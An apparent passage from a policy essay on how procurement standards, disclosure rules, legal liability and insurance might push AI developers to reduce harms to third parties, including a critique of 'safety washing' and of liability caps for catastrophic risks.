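Tomei and colleagues give the US military as an example of procurement, since it requires suppliers to meet one of three levels of cybersecurity and to prove it. They also cite Walmart and Apple, which set requirements for their suppliers' working conditions and environmental impact. Walmart's and Apple's requirements are an encouraging precedent because they protect people outside the sale. But shoppers can read about a bad factory and blame the brand on the product, while a bank's clients are less likely to know which model the bank uses, and even less likely to know what that model did for somebody else.

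Their other cases are weaker evidence about harm to strangers. Owners of commercial buildings protected their own property when they installed new roofs to lower their insurance premiums. After criticism of its video calls, Zoom hired outside security firms and improved its encryption, which protected its own users. Investors pressed BP to disclose more about its risks after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but BP had paid $65 billion for the clean-up and legal settlements, so they had a financial reason to care about the damage to other people.

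Standard measures also give developers a reason to improve their scores instead of their models. Tomei and colleagues worry about "safety washing", in which a company looks safer without becoming safer, and hope that common definitions will prevent it. But a developer rewarded for the share of its computing power that goes to safety can relabel ordinary reliability tests as safety work. A joint standard could do more harm than one buyer's demands, because more buyers would reward the same measure. In the earlier model of a developer with two tasks, when k was 0.5, doubling the reward for the measured task also doubled the loss of effort on the unmeasured one, from 0.67 to 1.33.

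Disclosure can also reduce competition. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which tripling compliance costs could cut a start-up's operating margin from 13 per cent to −7 per cent, and they recommend lighter requirements for small companies. Buyers also have reason to want lighter requirements, since each developer that closes leaves them one fewer to switch to. But a small developer can train a dangerous model, so buyers couldn't safely exempt it from every test.

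### When the victims aren't customers

Legal liability could give developers, insurers and buyers a reason to consider losses to third parties. If a hospital could sue the developer whose model helped someone attack it, the developer's insurer would want to know how readily the developer's models help attackers, and would charge more if they did so readily. If the hospital could also sue the company that had used the model, buyers would have a reason to ask about this too.

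Governments could also help the insurance market develop. Allen (2026) proposes four policies for this in the United States in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Allen's stated aim is for insurance to speed up AI adoption, but that would make people safer only if insurers also demanded safer models.

Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. In the earlier example, a precaution reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000, so it was worth $10 million a year to the world. If the developer and its insurers could pay only $20 billion, the precaution would be worth $2 million a year to them, and they would reject it if it cost $3 million a year. A regulator could require it anyway. Anthropic has asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the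 brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). Unlike a bank's requirements, such checks could also apply to models that a developer never sells.
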